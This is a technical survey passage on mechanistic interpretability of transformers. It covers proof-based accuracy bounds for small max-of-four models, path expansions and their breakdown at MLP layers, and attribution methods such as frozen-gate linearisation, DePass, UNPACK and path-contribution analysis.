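Gross and colleagues trained 151 models, each from a different random seed, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each number is one token, and only the answer at the last position counts. Each model has 8,320 weights, with one layer, one head, a 32-dimensional stream, and no biases, MLP layers or layer normalisation. Training used fewer than 2.5% of the 16.8 million possible lists, and the models' average accuracy over all possible lists is 99.92%.

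With one head, the logits are the sum of the direct path and the head's term. The models add a position vector to each embedding at the start, so the QK and OV circuits each split into a token part and a position part. The direct path needs no such split because it always starts at the last position. This gives five tables, which look much the same in all 151 models:

| Table | Size | Typical content |
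|---|---|---|
| QK circuit, tokens | 64 × 64 | The score rises by about 1.24 when the source number rises by 1, whatever the last number is |
| QK circuit, positions | 64 × 4 | Entries of about 0.3 |
| OV circuit, tokens | 64 × 64 | A number's own logit is on average about 22 above the others |
| OV circuit, positions | 4 × 64 | Negligible entries |
| Direct path | 64 × 64 | Entries of about 2.5 |

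The head therefore attends mostly to the largest number and copies it. A number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but only about 0.01% of lists consist entirely of such numbers. Setting the position part of the QK circuit to zero left the accuracy almost unchanged, at 99.93%.

A proof based on this summary has to bound the effect of everything the summary leaves out. Each proof consists of a general argument and a computation. The argument shows that, for any weights, the computation never returns a number above the true accuracy. Running the computation on one model's weights then gives a guaranteed minimum accuracy for that model. The argument is the same for every model, so Gross and colleagues measure the length of a proof by the number of operations in the computation. The computation must assume the worst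 case for anything the explanation leaves open, which they describe as an ablation that replaces the unexplained parts with the most harmful values possible instead of zeros or averages.

### Bounding the margin on one list

Let $m$ be the largest number in a list and $c$ any wrong answer. The model is right if the margin $\ell_m - \ell_c$ is positive for every $c$. Suppose that the head gives $m$ an attention weight of at least $p$. Suppose also that full attention to $m$ would add at least $g$ to the margin, that full attention to any other number would lower it by at most $w$, and that everything else lowers it by at most $e$. The head's contribution is a weighted average, so

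$$\ell_m - \ell_c \ge p\,g - (1-p)\,w - e .$$

With $g = w = 20$ and $e = 3$, round numbers close to the trained models' averages, the bound is $40p - 23$, which is positive if $p$ is above 0.575.

The QK circuit supplies $p$. If $n$ other positions have scores at least $\delta$ below that of $m$, and the rest get almost no attention, then

$$p \ge \frac{1}{1 + n e^{-\delta}} .$$

The hardest lists contain numbers just below the maximum. For a list with one 50, some 49s and otherwise much smaller numbers, $\delta$ is 1.24:

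| Number of 49s | Attention on 50, at least | Margin, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.77 | 8.0 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 0.53 | −1.6 |

The list with three 49s must count as a failure in the proof, although the model may well get it right. If the direct path contributed nothing, the margin would be about 1.4. The bound is lower because it assumes that the direct path reduces the margin by the largest amount it could for any input.

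A proof that ignored the QK circuit would have to allow for $p = 0$. It would then guarantee an accuracy of 0%.

### Covering many lists at once

Bounding each list separately would still take 16.8 million steps. Gross and colleagues reduce the number of steps by using what they call pure sequences, in which all numbers other than the largest and the last are equal. They prove that the model is right on a list if it is right on every pure sequence made from the list's numbers that keeps the list's largest and last numbers.

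The reason lies in the softmax. For a fixed wrong answer $c$, let $u_x$ be the exponential of the attention score of a number $x$, and let $v_x$ be what full attention to $x$ adds to the logit of $c$ minus the logit of $m$. Suppose the list contains two other numbers, $x$ and $y$. Leaving out the effects of position, the head contributes

$$\frac{N + u_x v_x + u_y v_y}{Z + u_x + u_y} ,$$

where $N$ and $Z$ collect the terms for the largest and the last number. The numerator is the average of $N + 2u_x v_x$ and $N + 2u_y v_y$, and the denominator is the average of $Z + 2u_x$ and $Z + 2u_y$. A fraction formed in this way always lies between the two original fractions. So replacing both numbers by $x$, or both by $y$, gives a list that is at least as hard for the model.

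The computation now has to check only about 179,000 combinations, each made up of a largest number, a last number, one other number and how often that other number occurs. For each combination, it uses an upper limit on how much the order of the numbers can worsen the model's output.

Counting then extends the result to mixed lists. Suppose the largest number is 50, the last is 31, and the pure sequences with two copies of a third number fail only when that number is 48 or 49. Any mixture of the other 48 numbers below 50 is then guaranteed to be correct. This covers $3 \times 48^2 = 6{,}912$ of the $3 \times 50^2 = 7{,}500$ such lists, where 3 is the number of possible positions for the 50.

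Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof because the number of operations grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. It guarantees an average accuracy of at least 95.3%, while the true accuracy is 99.92%, and takes about $2^{25}$ operations instead of $2^{47}$. The rest of the reduction comes from computing the five tables once and reusing them.

The method's advantage over checking every list grows with the length of the lists. It guarantees an accuracy of at least 94.1% for models trained on lists of five numbers, 91.4% for ten and 88.4% for twenty, in under two minutes. The true accuracies, estimated by sampling, are at least 99.5%. Checking every list of twenty numbers would take about $2^{148}$ operations, roughly $2^{70}$ times the computation used to train GPT-3.

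### Cheaper proofs

A proof that takes less than cubic time can't go through every triple of largest, last and other number. It has to handle these numbers two at a time and combine the results, which loses information in two ways. First, the proof counts some lists with a number too close to the maximum as failures. Second, when two tables depend on the same number, bounding each table separately allows that number to have a different value in each bound.

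Gross and colleagues reduce the second loss by rearranging the terms. Suppose that $f(x,y)$ is 10 for $y=1$ and 0 for $y=2$, while $g(y,z)$ is between −1 and 1 for $y=1$ and between 9 and 11 for $y=2$. The sum is never below 9, but the separate minima add up to −1. If we move the average of $g$ over $z$ into $f$, the first function becomes 10 everywhere. What remains of $g$ is at least −1, so the separate minima now add up to 9. In their proof, this step raises the guaranteed accuracy from 35% to 70%.

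Further variants replace tables with low-rank approximations. The token part of the QK circuit is nearly rank one because the score depends mainly on the size of the source number. Its largest singular value, which measures the strength of its strongest component, is about 7,800, and the second largest is 13. A proof can compute the main component exactly and put an upper limit on the rest.

How it limits the rest matters a great deal. Only differences within a row affect the attention weights, so one can bound those differences directly. For a product of two matrices,

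$$\big|(AB)_{ij} - (AB)_{ik}\big| \le \sum_n |A_{in}|\, \max_{j,k} |B_{nj} - B_{nk}| ,$$

and evaluating the right-hand side does not require the full product. With this step, the proof guarantees 67.5%. With the singular value decomposition alone, it guarantees 28.4%. When the researchers treated the direct path in this way, the decomposition alone guaranteed only about 57 of the 16.8 million lists.

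| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every list | 99.92% | $2^{47}$ | $2^{30}$ |
| Cubic | 95.3% | $2^{25}$ | $2^{14}$ |
| Below cubic | 70.2% | $2^{21}$ | $2^{13}$ |
| Low-rank QK circuit | 67.5% | $2^{22}$ | $2^{12}$ |
| Low-rank direct path | 63.3% | $2^{21}$ | $2^{13}$ |
| Low-rank QK circuit and direct path | 61.0% | $2^{21}$ | $2^{13}$ |
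| Cheapest treatment of the QK circuit | 31.6% | $2^{21}$ | $2^{12}$ |

The guarantees are averages over the 151 models, and the last two columns are estimates rounded to powers of two. All of these proofs require multiplying out the full OV circuit. Gross and colleagues relate this to a gap in their understanding of how the OV circuit acts much like an identity matrix on 64 tokens although its rank is at most 32. They could not explain this well enough to bound the circuit with less computation.

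### Short proofs and tight bounds

The last column of the table is their measure of how much a proof leaves unexplained. It counts the numbers someone would still have to look up in the model if the proof's assumptions about the model's structure were correct. Checking every list assumes no structure, so it leaves 64 logits for each of $64^4$ lists, or $2^{30}$ numbers. Splitting the model into paths leaves only the 12,800 entries of the five tables.

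Across 102 proof strategies, shorter proofs tended to leave fewer numbers unexplained. Gross and colleagues conclude that short proofs both require and provide understanding of the mechanism. They call the correlation suggestive, and part of it arises by construction, since a proof that goes through fewer numbers usually needs fewer operations. The largest savings come from the path split and from considering numbers two at a time. The low-rank approximations save no operations at this model size and would do so only in models with larger vocabularies.

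Shorter proofs also gave looser bounds because they rely on stronger simplifications, which the models do not follow exactly. Among proofs of the same kind, explanations that fit the model better gave tighter bounds. For example, the rank-one proofs guaranteed a higher accuracy for models whose QK circuit was closer to rank one. For the proofs that used the decomposition alone, closeness to rank one accounted for 41% of the variation in guaranteed accuracy between models.

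### Small errors that multiply

The main obstacle to shorter proofs is that error bounds become too loose when one simplifies the factors of a circuit instead of their product. The token part of the QK circuit is a product of four matrices: the embedding on each side and the query and key matrices between them. A rank-one approximation of the product has a small error. But when Gross and colleagues approximated each factor separately and assumed that the errors combine in the worst possible way, the error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the guaranteed accuracy was trivial.

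Suppose each of four factors has a main part of size 10 and an error of size at most 1. The main part of the product can then have size 10,000, while the error could be as large as $11^4 - 10^4 = 4{,}641$. In a real model, most of each error may point in directions that the neighbouring factors map close to zero. If every term that mixes main parts and errors vanished, the only error left would be the product of the four errors, which has size at most 1. Proving a smaller bound this way would require showing how the errors align with the neighbouring factors, and the obvious way to find out is to multiply the matrices, which is the computation the proof was meant to avoid.

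Gross and colleagues suspect that such errors often don't build up for reasons that have no short explanation. In that case, a model could be accurate even if no short proof of its accuracy exists. They suggest replacing worst-case proofs with arguments about the typical case, which would give up the strict guarantee.

### Comparison with weight reading and ablation

A lower bound on one attention weight depends on every other score in the row, so a proof must account for whatever prevents a head from using a large table entry. A list of large entries can omit this, as in the earlier example where a high score for a name kept a head from attending to a colour.

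*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) directly compares proofs with interventions, using 100 networks trained to combine rearrangements of five objects. Each network receives two of the 120 possible rearrangements, and the correct output is the result of performing one after the other. The networks have one hidden layer of neurons and no attention.

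For each network, the proof constructs an idealised version that follows the explanation exactly. It then checks whether the idealised network's margin exceeds the largest possible difference between its logits and the original network's. The idealised network treats all inputs symmetrically, so a single run gives its margin. The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for checking every input. It guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks, but gave no guarantee for about half. Many of the networks it failed on did not fit the explanation.

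An earlier explanation by Stander and colleagues gave a lower bound of 0% on accuracy for every network. They had supported it with interventions, but Wu and colleagues got similar results from the same interventions on a network for which that explanation cannot be right. Wu and colleagues conclude that a tight bound is strong evidence for an explanation, but they don't consider a useless bound strong evidence against one, because the translation into a proof may have been unnecessarily crude.

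An accuracy bound alone doesn't support an explanation of the model, because checking every input gives a perfect bound without any explanation. The bound becomes evidence only when its proof is also much shorter than checking every input. The guarantee also requires exact definitions of a correct answer and of the set of inputs, which are easy to give for lists of numbers but not for ordinary text. The theorems of Gross and colleagues apply to exact arithmetic, while the models and the proof computations use rounded numbers. Gross and colleagues did not resolve this difference, but they expect that existing methods can.

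### Other architectures and larger models

Gross and colleagues planned to extend the method to one-layer transformers with MLP layers, trained to add numbers and keep the remainder after division. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that earlier explanations of such models treated the MLP as a black box. It explains the MLP's neurons as approximating an integral by a sum, and according to Wu and colleagues, it uses this to bound the model's error in linear time.

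*Provably Overwhelming Transformer Models with Designed Inputs* (Stambler, Nezhadi and Coudron, 2025) covers more of a standard transformer. Its algorithm works on a trained one-layer model with an attention head, an MLP, layer normalisation and rotary encoding. It can prove that a given text fixes the model's output no matter what text follows, up to a certain length. The proof does not show that the output is correct.

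For larger models, writing each proof by hand becomes the bottleneck. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a way to construct proofs automatically from a crosscoder, an additional network trained to describe a model's internal vectors in many layers with a single set of features. If the features' description of layer $l-1$ is off by at most $\varepsilon_{l-1}$, the error in the next layer satisfies

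$$\varepsilon_l \le K_l\, \varepsilon_{l-1} + \delta_l .$$

$K_l$ is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference, and $\delta_l$ is the error from predicting the layer's output with the features. Errors can again multiply with depth. If $K_l = 3$ in every layer, ten layers could magnify an initial error by a factor of about 59,000.

The experiments used a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories. The method gave a meaningful bound for a single MLP layer but none for the whole model. Much of the error arises when several features affect the same neuron. Training the crosscoder to avoid this helped. In the second layer, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron preserved 63% of the performance that the full set of features recovered, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder. Even the full set recovered much less in deeper layers. On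 a scale where 1 means no loss of performance, its score fell from above 0.9 in the first layer to 0.13 in the last.

The successful accuracy bounds are all for networks with a single layer of heads or neurons, where no head takes another's output as input, so they don't cover virtual heads or induction heads. Gross and colleagues mention a proof by Nichani and colleagues that training produces induction heads in a simplified two-layer attention-only model, but that proof is about the training process and doesn't bound the accuracy of a particular set of trained weights.

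## Full language models: where the exact sum stops

Ordinary language models alternate attention layers with MLP layers, and an MLP layer stays non-linear even when every attention pattern is frozen. The sum over paths is therefore exact only for parts of a model that contain no MLP. To extend the sum to full models, researchers have changed the MLP, approximated it, or frozen parts of it along with the attention patterns.

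### Why an MLP layer blocks the expansion

An MLP layer works on the stream vector $x$ at one position. It multiplies $x$ by an input matrix $W_I$, applies an activation function $f$ to each entry of the result, and multiplies by an output matrix $W_M$:

$$m(x) = W_M\, f(W_I\, x) .$$

Each entry that passes through $f$ is a neuron. The two matrices distribute over sums, but $f(a+b)$ generally differs from $f(a) + f(b)$. The simplest common choice of $f$ is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. GPT-2 uses GeLU, a smooth version of ReLU.

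Suppose a neuron detects the phrase "New York", and suppose that at "York" the direct path adds 1 to the neuron's input, a previous-token head adds 1 because the previous token is "New", and a bias subtracts 1. With ReLU, the neuron's output is $\max(0, 1+1-1) = 1$. If either path is missing, the output is 0, so running each path separately and adding the results gives 0 instead of 1.

*The Residual Expansion*, a post on the forum LessWrong, overlooked this. It expanded an attention layer followed by an MLP layer as

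$$(\text{MLP} + \text{Id}) \circ (\text{Att} + \text{Id}) = \text{MLP} \circ \text{Att} + \text{MLP} + \text{Att} + \text{Id} ,$$

where $\circ$ means that the function on the right acts first. It then extended this to a sum over all chains of components in a deep model. A commenter replied that the equation fails because $\text{MLP} \circ (\text{Att} + \text{Id})$ is not $\text{MLP} \circ \text{Att} + \text{MLP}$, and the post's author agreed. In the "New York" example, the neuron's output is 1 on the left side and 0 on the right. The equation also fails for an attention layer that follows an MLP, unless its patterns are frozen.

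The commenter explained that two related statements do hold. First, the final stream vector is exactly the embedding plus the output of every component, although each output depends on everything before it. Second, one can redraw the network as a tree with a separate copy of each component for every path. An experimenter can then change what enters one branch and leave the others alone, although the output is not the sum of the branches. When the author asked what use the tree was without the sum, the commenter pointed to experiments such as those of Veit and colleagues on path length.

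Another commenter suggested that the deviation from linearity might be small in practice, since averaging the weights of two trained models often gives a working model. This is weak evidence because averaging tests how a model's output depends on its weights, while the path sum requires the output to be linear in the residual stream.

### Paths into the first MLP and out of the last one

The expansion still works up to the first activation function. For a one-layer transformer with an MLP, Elhage and colleagues write the inputs of the neurons as

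$$a_\text{pre} = \text{Id} \otimes W_I W_E + \sum_h A^h \otimes \big(W_I W_{OV}^h W_E\big) .$$

This is the formula for the logits of a one-layer model with $W_I$ in place of $W_U$. Each neuron has one list of weights for the present token and one for each head, and each list has an entry for every token in the vocabulary. In the example, the entry for "York" in the present-token list is 1, and so is the entry for "New" in the previous-token head's list. Elhage and colleagues compare this to a neuron in an image-recognition network, which has one set of weights for each relative position instead of each head.

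At the output end, the matrix $W_U W_M$ gives each neuron's direct effect on each logit. For neurons in the last MLP layer, this is the entire effect, apart from the scale of the final normalisation, because no later layer uses their output. Neurons in earlier layers also affect the logits through later layers.

In a deeper model, paths break into segments that run from a token or a neuron's output to a neuron's input or a logit. With frozen attention patterns, the expansion is exact within each segment. Connecting the segments requires knowing what each neuron responds to, and Elhage and colleagues had little success working this out. They did better with neurons about 5% of the way through a model, which often respond to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the dimensions of the residual stream by 100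 to 1, so their outputs have to share directions.

An attention-only analysis of a standard model leaves out the MLP layers and much of what the heads do, since many heads exchange information with neurons. But Elhage and colleagues found circuits in large models that consist only of heads and embeddings, including many induction heads that use K-composition with a previous-token head.

### Changing or approximating the activation function

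A bilinear MLP, such as the one in *Weight-based Decomposition*, multiplies two linear functions of the stream instead of applying an activation function. If the stream vector is a sum of components $f_a$, then

$$W_M \big( (W x) \odot (V x) \big) = \sum_a \sum_b W_M \big( (W f_a) \odot (V f_b) \big) .$$

The expansion is exact on every text given the attention patterns and the normalisation, but each term now corresponds to a pair of paths. A bilinear neuron can detect "New York" by multiplying the contribution from "New" by the contribution from "York", and the expansion has a term for this pair.

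The number of terms grows much faster than in an attention-only model. After one layer of 12 heads, the stream has 13 components, which gives the bilinear layer 169 pairs to multiply. The next bilinear layer multiplies these products with each other, so its terms can involve four paths. After twelve layers, a single term can involve $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ paths. The method also requires a model built with bilinear layers, so it does not work on an existing model that uses GeLU.

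Jet expansions leave the model unchanged and approximate its functions. A jet is a Taylor polynomial, which matches a function's value and first few derivatives at some point. To approximate $f(a+b)$, the expansion evaluates the polynomials around $a$ and around $b$ at $a+b$ and takes their weighted average. For $f(z) = z^2$ with $a = 2$, $b = 1$ and equal weights, the true value is 9. Degree-zero polynomials give $(4+1)/2 = 2.5$, degree-one polynomials give $(8+5)/2 = 6.5$, and degree-two polynomials give exactly 9.

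At degree zero, each term depends on one component alone, so the result looks like the sum in *The Residual Expansion* with a weight on every term. It can also be just as inaccurate, and for the "New York" neuron it gives 0 because neither path activates the neuron alone. Higher degrees reduce the error for components that are small compared with the range over which the function bends, but they bring back terms that mix paths. A GeLU is not a polynomial, so some error always remains.

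### Freezing the MLPs as well

One can record part of the activation function on a given text and hold that part fixed, instead of approximating the function. Many activation functions multiply their input by a gate. Swish, for example, is $z\,\sigma(z)$, where the gate $\sigma(z)$ lies between 0 and 1. If the gate keeps its recorded value, the function becomes multiplication by a constant.

Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, did this for whole language models with up to 70 billion parameters, from families such as Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3. He froze the attention patterns, the scale in every normalisation layer, and the non-linear factor in every MLP. The model's final vector is then a sum with one matrix per input token,

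$$y = \sum_i J_i\, x_i ,$$

where $x_i$ is the embedding of token $i$. Each matrix $J_i$ adds up everything that reaches the output from that token along any path. The typical error was about one millionth of the typical size of the output in 32-bit arithmetic and about one thousandth in 16-bit arithmetic, so it shrinks with the precision of the numbers. The ordinary derivative does not reproduce the output in this way. As Golden stresses, the matrices are valid only for the text on which he computed them, not even for nearby inputs.

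As with frozen attention patterns, reproducing one output exactly is a weak test. Golden's matrices are informative because they come from the model's weights. For the text "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B predicted "most". The matrices' strongest output directions corresponded to words such as "most" and "one", and some of their strongest input directions corresponded to "bridge" and "Marin".

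The choice of what to freeze also affects the explanation. In Llama 3, an MLP neuron multiplies a Swish of one linear function of the stream by another linear function, and Golden freezes the Swish. Suppose the Swish is 3 and depends only on "New", while the other factor is 2 and depends only on "York". Freezing the Swish attributes the whole output of 6 to "York". Freezing the other factor and the gate inside the Swish instead would also reproduce the output exactly, but would attribute all of it to "New".

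*DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) freezes the attention patterns, the normalisation scale and the complete output of every neuron. It splits the stream into components, for example one per input token, and carries each forward through the model. A neuron's frozen output no longer depends on its input, so the method needs a separate rule for dividing that output among the components. Each component receives a share given by a softmax over the components' contributions to the neuron's input. The shares sum to 1, so the components always sum to the model's actual stream vector.

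*Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) introduced UNPACK, which also freezes the neurons' outputs but works backwards from a logit. It divides the credit for a neuron in proportion to each component's contribution to the neuron's input. Proportional shares become huge when positive and negative contributions almost cancel. Contributions of 3 and −2.9 would get shares of 30 and −29. UNPACK therefore divides each contribution by the sum of the contributions or by 80% of the sum of their absolute values, whichever is larger in magnitude.

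The following table applies the three rules to a ReLU neuron that receives contributions of 3, 1 and −2, so its input and output are both 2.

| Rule | Credit for 3 | Credit for 1 | Credit for −2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen gate, as in Golden's method | 3 | 1 | −2 | 2 |
| Softmax shares, as in DePass | 1.75 | 0.24 | 0.01 | 2 |
| Proportional shares with a floor, as in UNPACK | 1.25 | 0.42 | −0.83 | 0.83 |

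The first two rules both give the correct total, but they differ on the component that lowered the neuron's activation. The softmax rule gives it a small positive credit. The credits under that rule also depend on how finely we divide the stream. If we split the component of 3 into two halves of 1.5, their combined credit falls from 1.75 to 1.52.

An exact total is evidently not enough to make an attribution useful, since UNPACK ranked input tokens better when it gave up the exact total. Chen and colleagues tested the ranking on 15 short texts by removing tokens in order of their credit. The ranking was about as good as chance without the floor, but better than chance on every text with a floor of 20% or more.

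A better test of the credits is to change the input and see whether they predict the effect. Hong and colleagues gave language models questions together with false information, used DePass to find the tokens that contributed most to a direction associated with untruthfulness, and masked those tokens. On one set of factual questions, Llama-2-7b-chat answered 57.5% correctly without added information and 10.2% with the false information. Masking the tokens DePass found raised accuracy to 43.1%, while an earlier masking method raised it to 25.7%. DePass did better than the earlier method in ten of twelve combinations of model and question set, and worse for both Qwen2 models on TruthfulQA.

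The attribution graphs of Ameisen and colleagues hold the attention patterns and the normalisation scale fixed and replace the MLPs with transcoders, networks trained to imitate MLP outputs using a small number of active features. The transcoders' errors on the recorded text are added as a constant term. The simplified model reproduces the output exactly on that text only because the sum includes these unexplained errors. Every path from one feature's output to the next feature's input is linear, as are the paths between neurons in Elhage and colleagues' account.

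Kamath and colleagues later added the attention patterns to these graphs and split the attention scores into terms for pairs of features. This split was also exact for given stream vectors, again if one includes the error terms, but the sum still did not include the softmax.

### How well contributions predict ablations

Chen and colleagues compared UNPACK with interventions more systematically. UNPACK treats heads and MLPs alike, as components that select from a set of values. A head uses its attention weights to select among source positions, and an MLP uses its neurons' activations to select among their output vectors. UNPACK needs a single run of the model and no second text for comparison. At each head, it sends a third of the credit back through each of the queries, keys and values, whereas the frozen path expansion sends all of a head's contribution through the values. The equal split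 is a convention that lets UNPACK trace where a head's attention came from, but it means the credits are not terms of the exact sum.

The first test concerned the strength of connections. A component's interaction score with a later head measures how much the component makes the head's attention scores vary across source positions, because shifting them all equally has no effect after the softmax. For a later MLP, the score is the size of the component's contribution to the neurons' inputs. Chen and colleagues summed each component's scores over all later heads or all later MLPs, using 1,000 sentences from the Pile. They then subtracted the component's output from the input to the later attention layers or the later MLPs, and measured the rise in perplexity on 200 other sentences.

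They did this for five sizes of Pythia, a family of language models. The table gives the rank correlation between components' scores and their ablation effects within each layer, averaged over layers. A value of 1 would mean that the two rankings agree perfectly.

| Model | Components ablated | Connections to attention layers | Connections to MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 56 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
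| Pythia-410M | 116 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 116 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 156 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 156 | 0.86 | 0.90 |

The correlations are high at every size, but the design makes high correlations easier to achieve. Chen and colleagues ablated only five components per layer and chose them to cover the range of scores, so the scores they compared were far apart. Each ablation also cut a component off from all later layers of one type at once. The test therefore shows that the scores rank components well, but it doesn't test any single connection between two components.

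For single connections, they turned to GPT-2 Small and the full version of the indirect-object task that Adhikari simplified. Wang and colleagues had found a circuit of 26 heads for this task using path patching, which replaces what travels along one connection with its value on another text. Name mover heads copy a name to the output. S-inhibition heads steer them away from the repeated name, which duplicate-token heads and induction heads detect. For each known connection, Chen and colleagues ranked all earlier heads by the credit they received through the relevant input of the later head, over 100 texts:

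| Connection | Input of the later head | Median rank of the expected group | Share of cases in which it appears | Median rank with first-layer heads included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-inhibition to name mover | Queries | 1 | 100% | 3 |
| Induction to S-inhibition | Values | 2 | 96% | 5 |
| Duplicate-token to S-inhibition | Values | 1 | 95% | 1 |
| Previous-token to induction | Keys | 3 | 98% | 7 |

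The method also distinguished between inputs to the same head. S-inhibition heads had a median rank of 1 for the name movers' queries but only 10 for their keys, where they appeared in 48% of cases. This agrees with the circuit Wang and colleagues described.

The test is lenient because each group's rank is that of its best-placed head. Other heads in the group can rank much lower, as in a second GPT-2 Small circuit, which continues texts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. Without first-layer components, every expected group had a member among the top four. But of the six heads that should feed one particular MLP, the best had rank 2 and the worst rank 31.

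### Contribution and causal effect

A component's contribution is its share in the computation the model performed on a text. Its causal effect is how much altering the component would change the output. The two can differ even for the "New York" neuron. Under a proportional rule, "New" and "York" each contribute 0.5 to the neuron's output of 1. But removing either reduces the output to 0, so each has a causal effect of 1, and the effects add up to twice the output.

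First-layer heads show a larger difference. Chen and colleagues compared the original texts with control texts in which no name repeats, so that the task disappears. These are the shares of credit that some heads received at the name movers:

| Head | Role in the circuit | Name repeats | No name repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer, head 8 | None | 13.3% | 13.6% |
| First layer, head 1 | Duplicate-token | 13.1% | 16.7% |
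| Ninth layer, head 6 | S-inhibition | 1.5% | 0.6% |

The first-layer heads received about nine times as much credit as the S-inhibition head, whether or not the task was present. Chen and colleagues suggest that they act like a bias, a contribution the model adds to every text. Such a component can be large without helping to choose between the names. Path patching would give it little weight, because replacing its output with the output on a control text changes almost nothing. Setting its output to zero might do far more damage, as in the ablations discussed earlier.

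The comparison with control texts suggests that the two can be told apart by looking for components that get less credit when the task is absent. In the third to seventh layers, heads from the known circuit appeared among the relevant inputs 30 to 70 percentage points less often on the control texts. The strongest other components dropped by at most 19 points in any layer. In the eighth and ninth layers, however, the circuit's heads dropped by only about 15 points.

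The sign is also unreliable in the first layer. Head 1 in that layer belongs to the circuit that Wang and colleagues established by intervention, yet its credit at the name movers rose on the control texts. The head writes to every position in every text, so its total credit doesn't show whether the model uses what the head writes about a repeated name. Chen and colleagues could not make the comparison for the task with years because they had no suitable control text. They conclude that measuring contributions complements interventions but does not replace them.

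### Paths that cancel

If two paths contribute 10 and −9.9 to a logit, both look important, although together they add only 0.1. The largest paths can therefore be misleading, and the total alone doesn't show that large contributions cancelled. Such cancellation is normal in transformers. Elhage and colleagues found neurons whose output weights point almost opposite to their input weights, and heads that attend to the present token and have mostly negative eigenvalues. They suspect these components delete information from the stream to make room. In the path expansion, each deletion appears as a pair of large terms with opposite signs.

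Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, offer a way to measure such cancellation in non-linear networks. They move the input gradually from a baseline $x'$, such as all zeros, to its actual value $x$. Along the way, they multiply the derivatives from each unit to the next along a path and add up the results:

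$$C_{i_0 \dots i_L} = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial a_{i_L}}{\partial a_{i_{L-1}}} \cdots \frac{\partial a_{i_1}}{\partial a_{i_0}}\, \big(x_{i_0} - x'_{i_0}\big)\, d\alpha .$$

Here $a_{i_l}$ is the activation of unit $i_l$ in layer $l$, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. By the chain rule, the contributions of all paths sum exactly to the difference between the outputs at $x$ and $x'$, and those of the paths through a given unit sum to that unit's contribution. In an attention-only model with frozen attention patterns, the derivatives are constant, and with a baseline of zero the formula gives the terms of the path expansion.

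Their smallest example computes $d = a + b - ab$, where an intermediate unit $c$ supplies the product. With a baseline of zero, the direct path from $a$ contributes $a$, and the path through $c$ contributes $-ab/2$, because the two inputs share the product equally. For $a = -1$ and $b = 2$, these contributions are −1 and 1, so the total contribution of $a$ is zero. Yet setting $a$ to zero would lower the output from 3 to 2. Removing an input can therefore change the output even when its contributions cancel.

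Liu and colleagues looked for cancellation in a trained network that recognises handwritten digits and has three hidden layers of 128 neurons. One neuron in the first hidden layer was active on images of a 3 but contributed almost nothing to the logit for 3, because large positive contributions from some of its 16,384 paths to that logit almost cancelled large negative contributions from others. For other digits, paths of similar strength added up to a large positive or negative total.

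Liu and colleagues report that in a model of the mouse retina, the strongest inhibitory paths converged on the same channels as the strongest excitatory ones. They also report opposing contributions between heads in a vision transformer. They point to GPT-2 Small, where some heads copy the correct name and others suppress it, but they did not test a language model themselves.

One reply to this challenge is that cancellation is a reason to look at paths, because the totals for single neurons or heads hide it. The sum stays exact however large its positive and negative parts are. Researchers can report both parts along with the total, and treat paths that cancel on every text as one group. They cannot discard small paths and assume that the rest are representative, because many small paths may together balance a large one.

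It is also hard to find the strong paths among so many. Liu and colleagues search for them by computing an upper limit on the contribution of any path with a given beginning, and always extending the beginning with the highest limit. Once the highest limit belongs to a complete path, no remaining path can be stronger. This worked on a laptop for a 12-layer network with about $10^{28}$ paths, and the running time was roughly proportional to the number of paths requested. The search isn't guaranteed to stay fast in other networks.

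Describing effects in terms of paths also saves little in the number of components needed. Liu and colleagues could reconstruct the digit neuron's effects from similar numbers of paths or later neurons. The fraction of its paths they needed was about 100 times smaller than the fraction of later neurons, but there are 64 times as many paths as neurons in the two later layers.

### Behaviour spread over several heads

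The path expansion treats each head as a unit because the architecture does, but a model may organise its computation differently. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, tested this on a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They wrote each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, much as Christensen and Smith did for a toy model, and trained the decomposition so that the model needs few pieces for each text. They also trained it so that removing unneeded pieces preserves the output, even when an adversary chooses which ones to remove.

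The model stores the queries of all heads in a layer in one large matrix, so a single piece can write to several heads. For head $h$, the QK matrix becomes

$$W_{QK}^h = \sum_{c} \sum_{c'} v_c \big( u_c^{h\top} u_{c'}^h \big) v_{c'}^\top .$$

The vectors $v_c$ and $v_{c'}$ are the directions that a query piece and a key piece read from the stream, and they are the same for every head. The number in brackets measures how strongly the two pieces interact in head $h$. It also depends on the distance between the two positions, because the model uses rotary encoding.

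In the layer Bushnaq and colleagues studied most closely, one head looked like a typical previous-token head. It put about 60% of its attention on the previous token, and several other heads also attended there. The researchers traced this to one query piece and one key piece, which were needed on 96.7% and 99.8% of all tokens. The two pieces interact strongly at short distances in several heads. Removing the query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly, while removing other query pieces made no visible difference.

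The same query piece also interacts with a key piece that responds to punctuation, line breaks and some common words such as "and". This second pair directs attention to earlier boundaries in the text, again in almost every head of the layer. Since several heads share a behaviour and also take part in others, labelling the first head "the previous-token head" leaves out both its other behaviours and the other heads involved.

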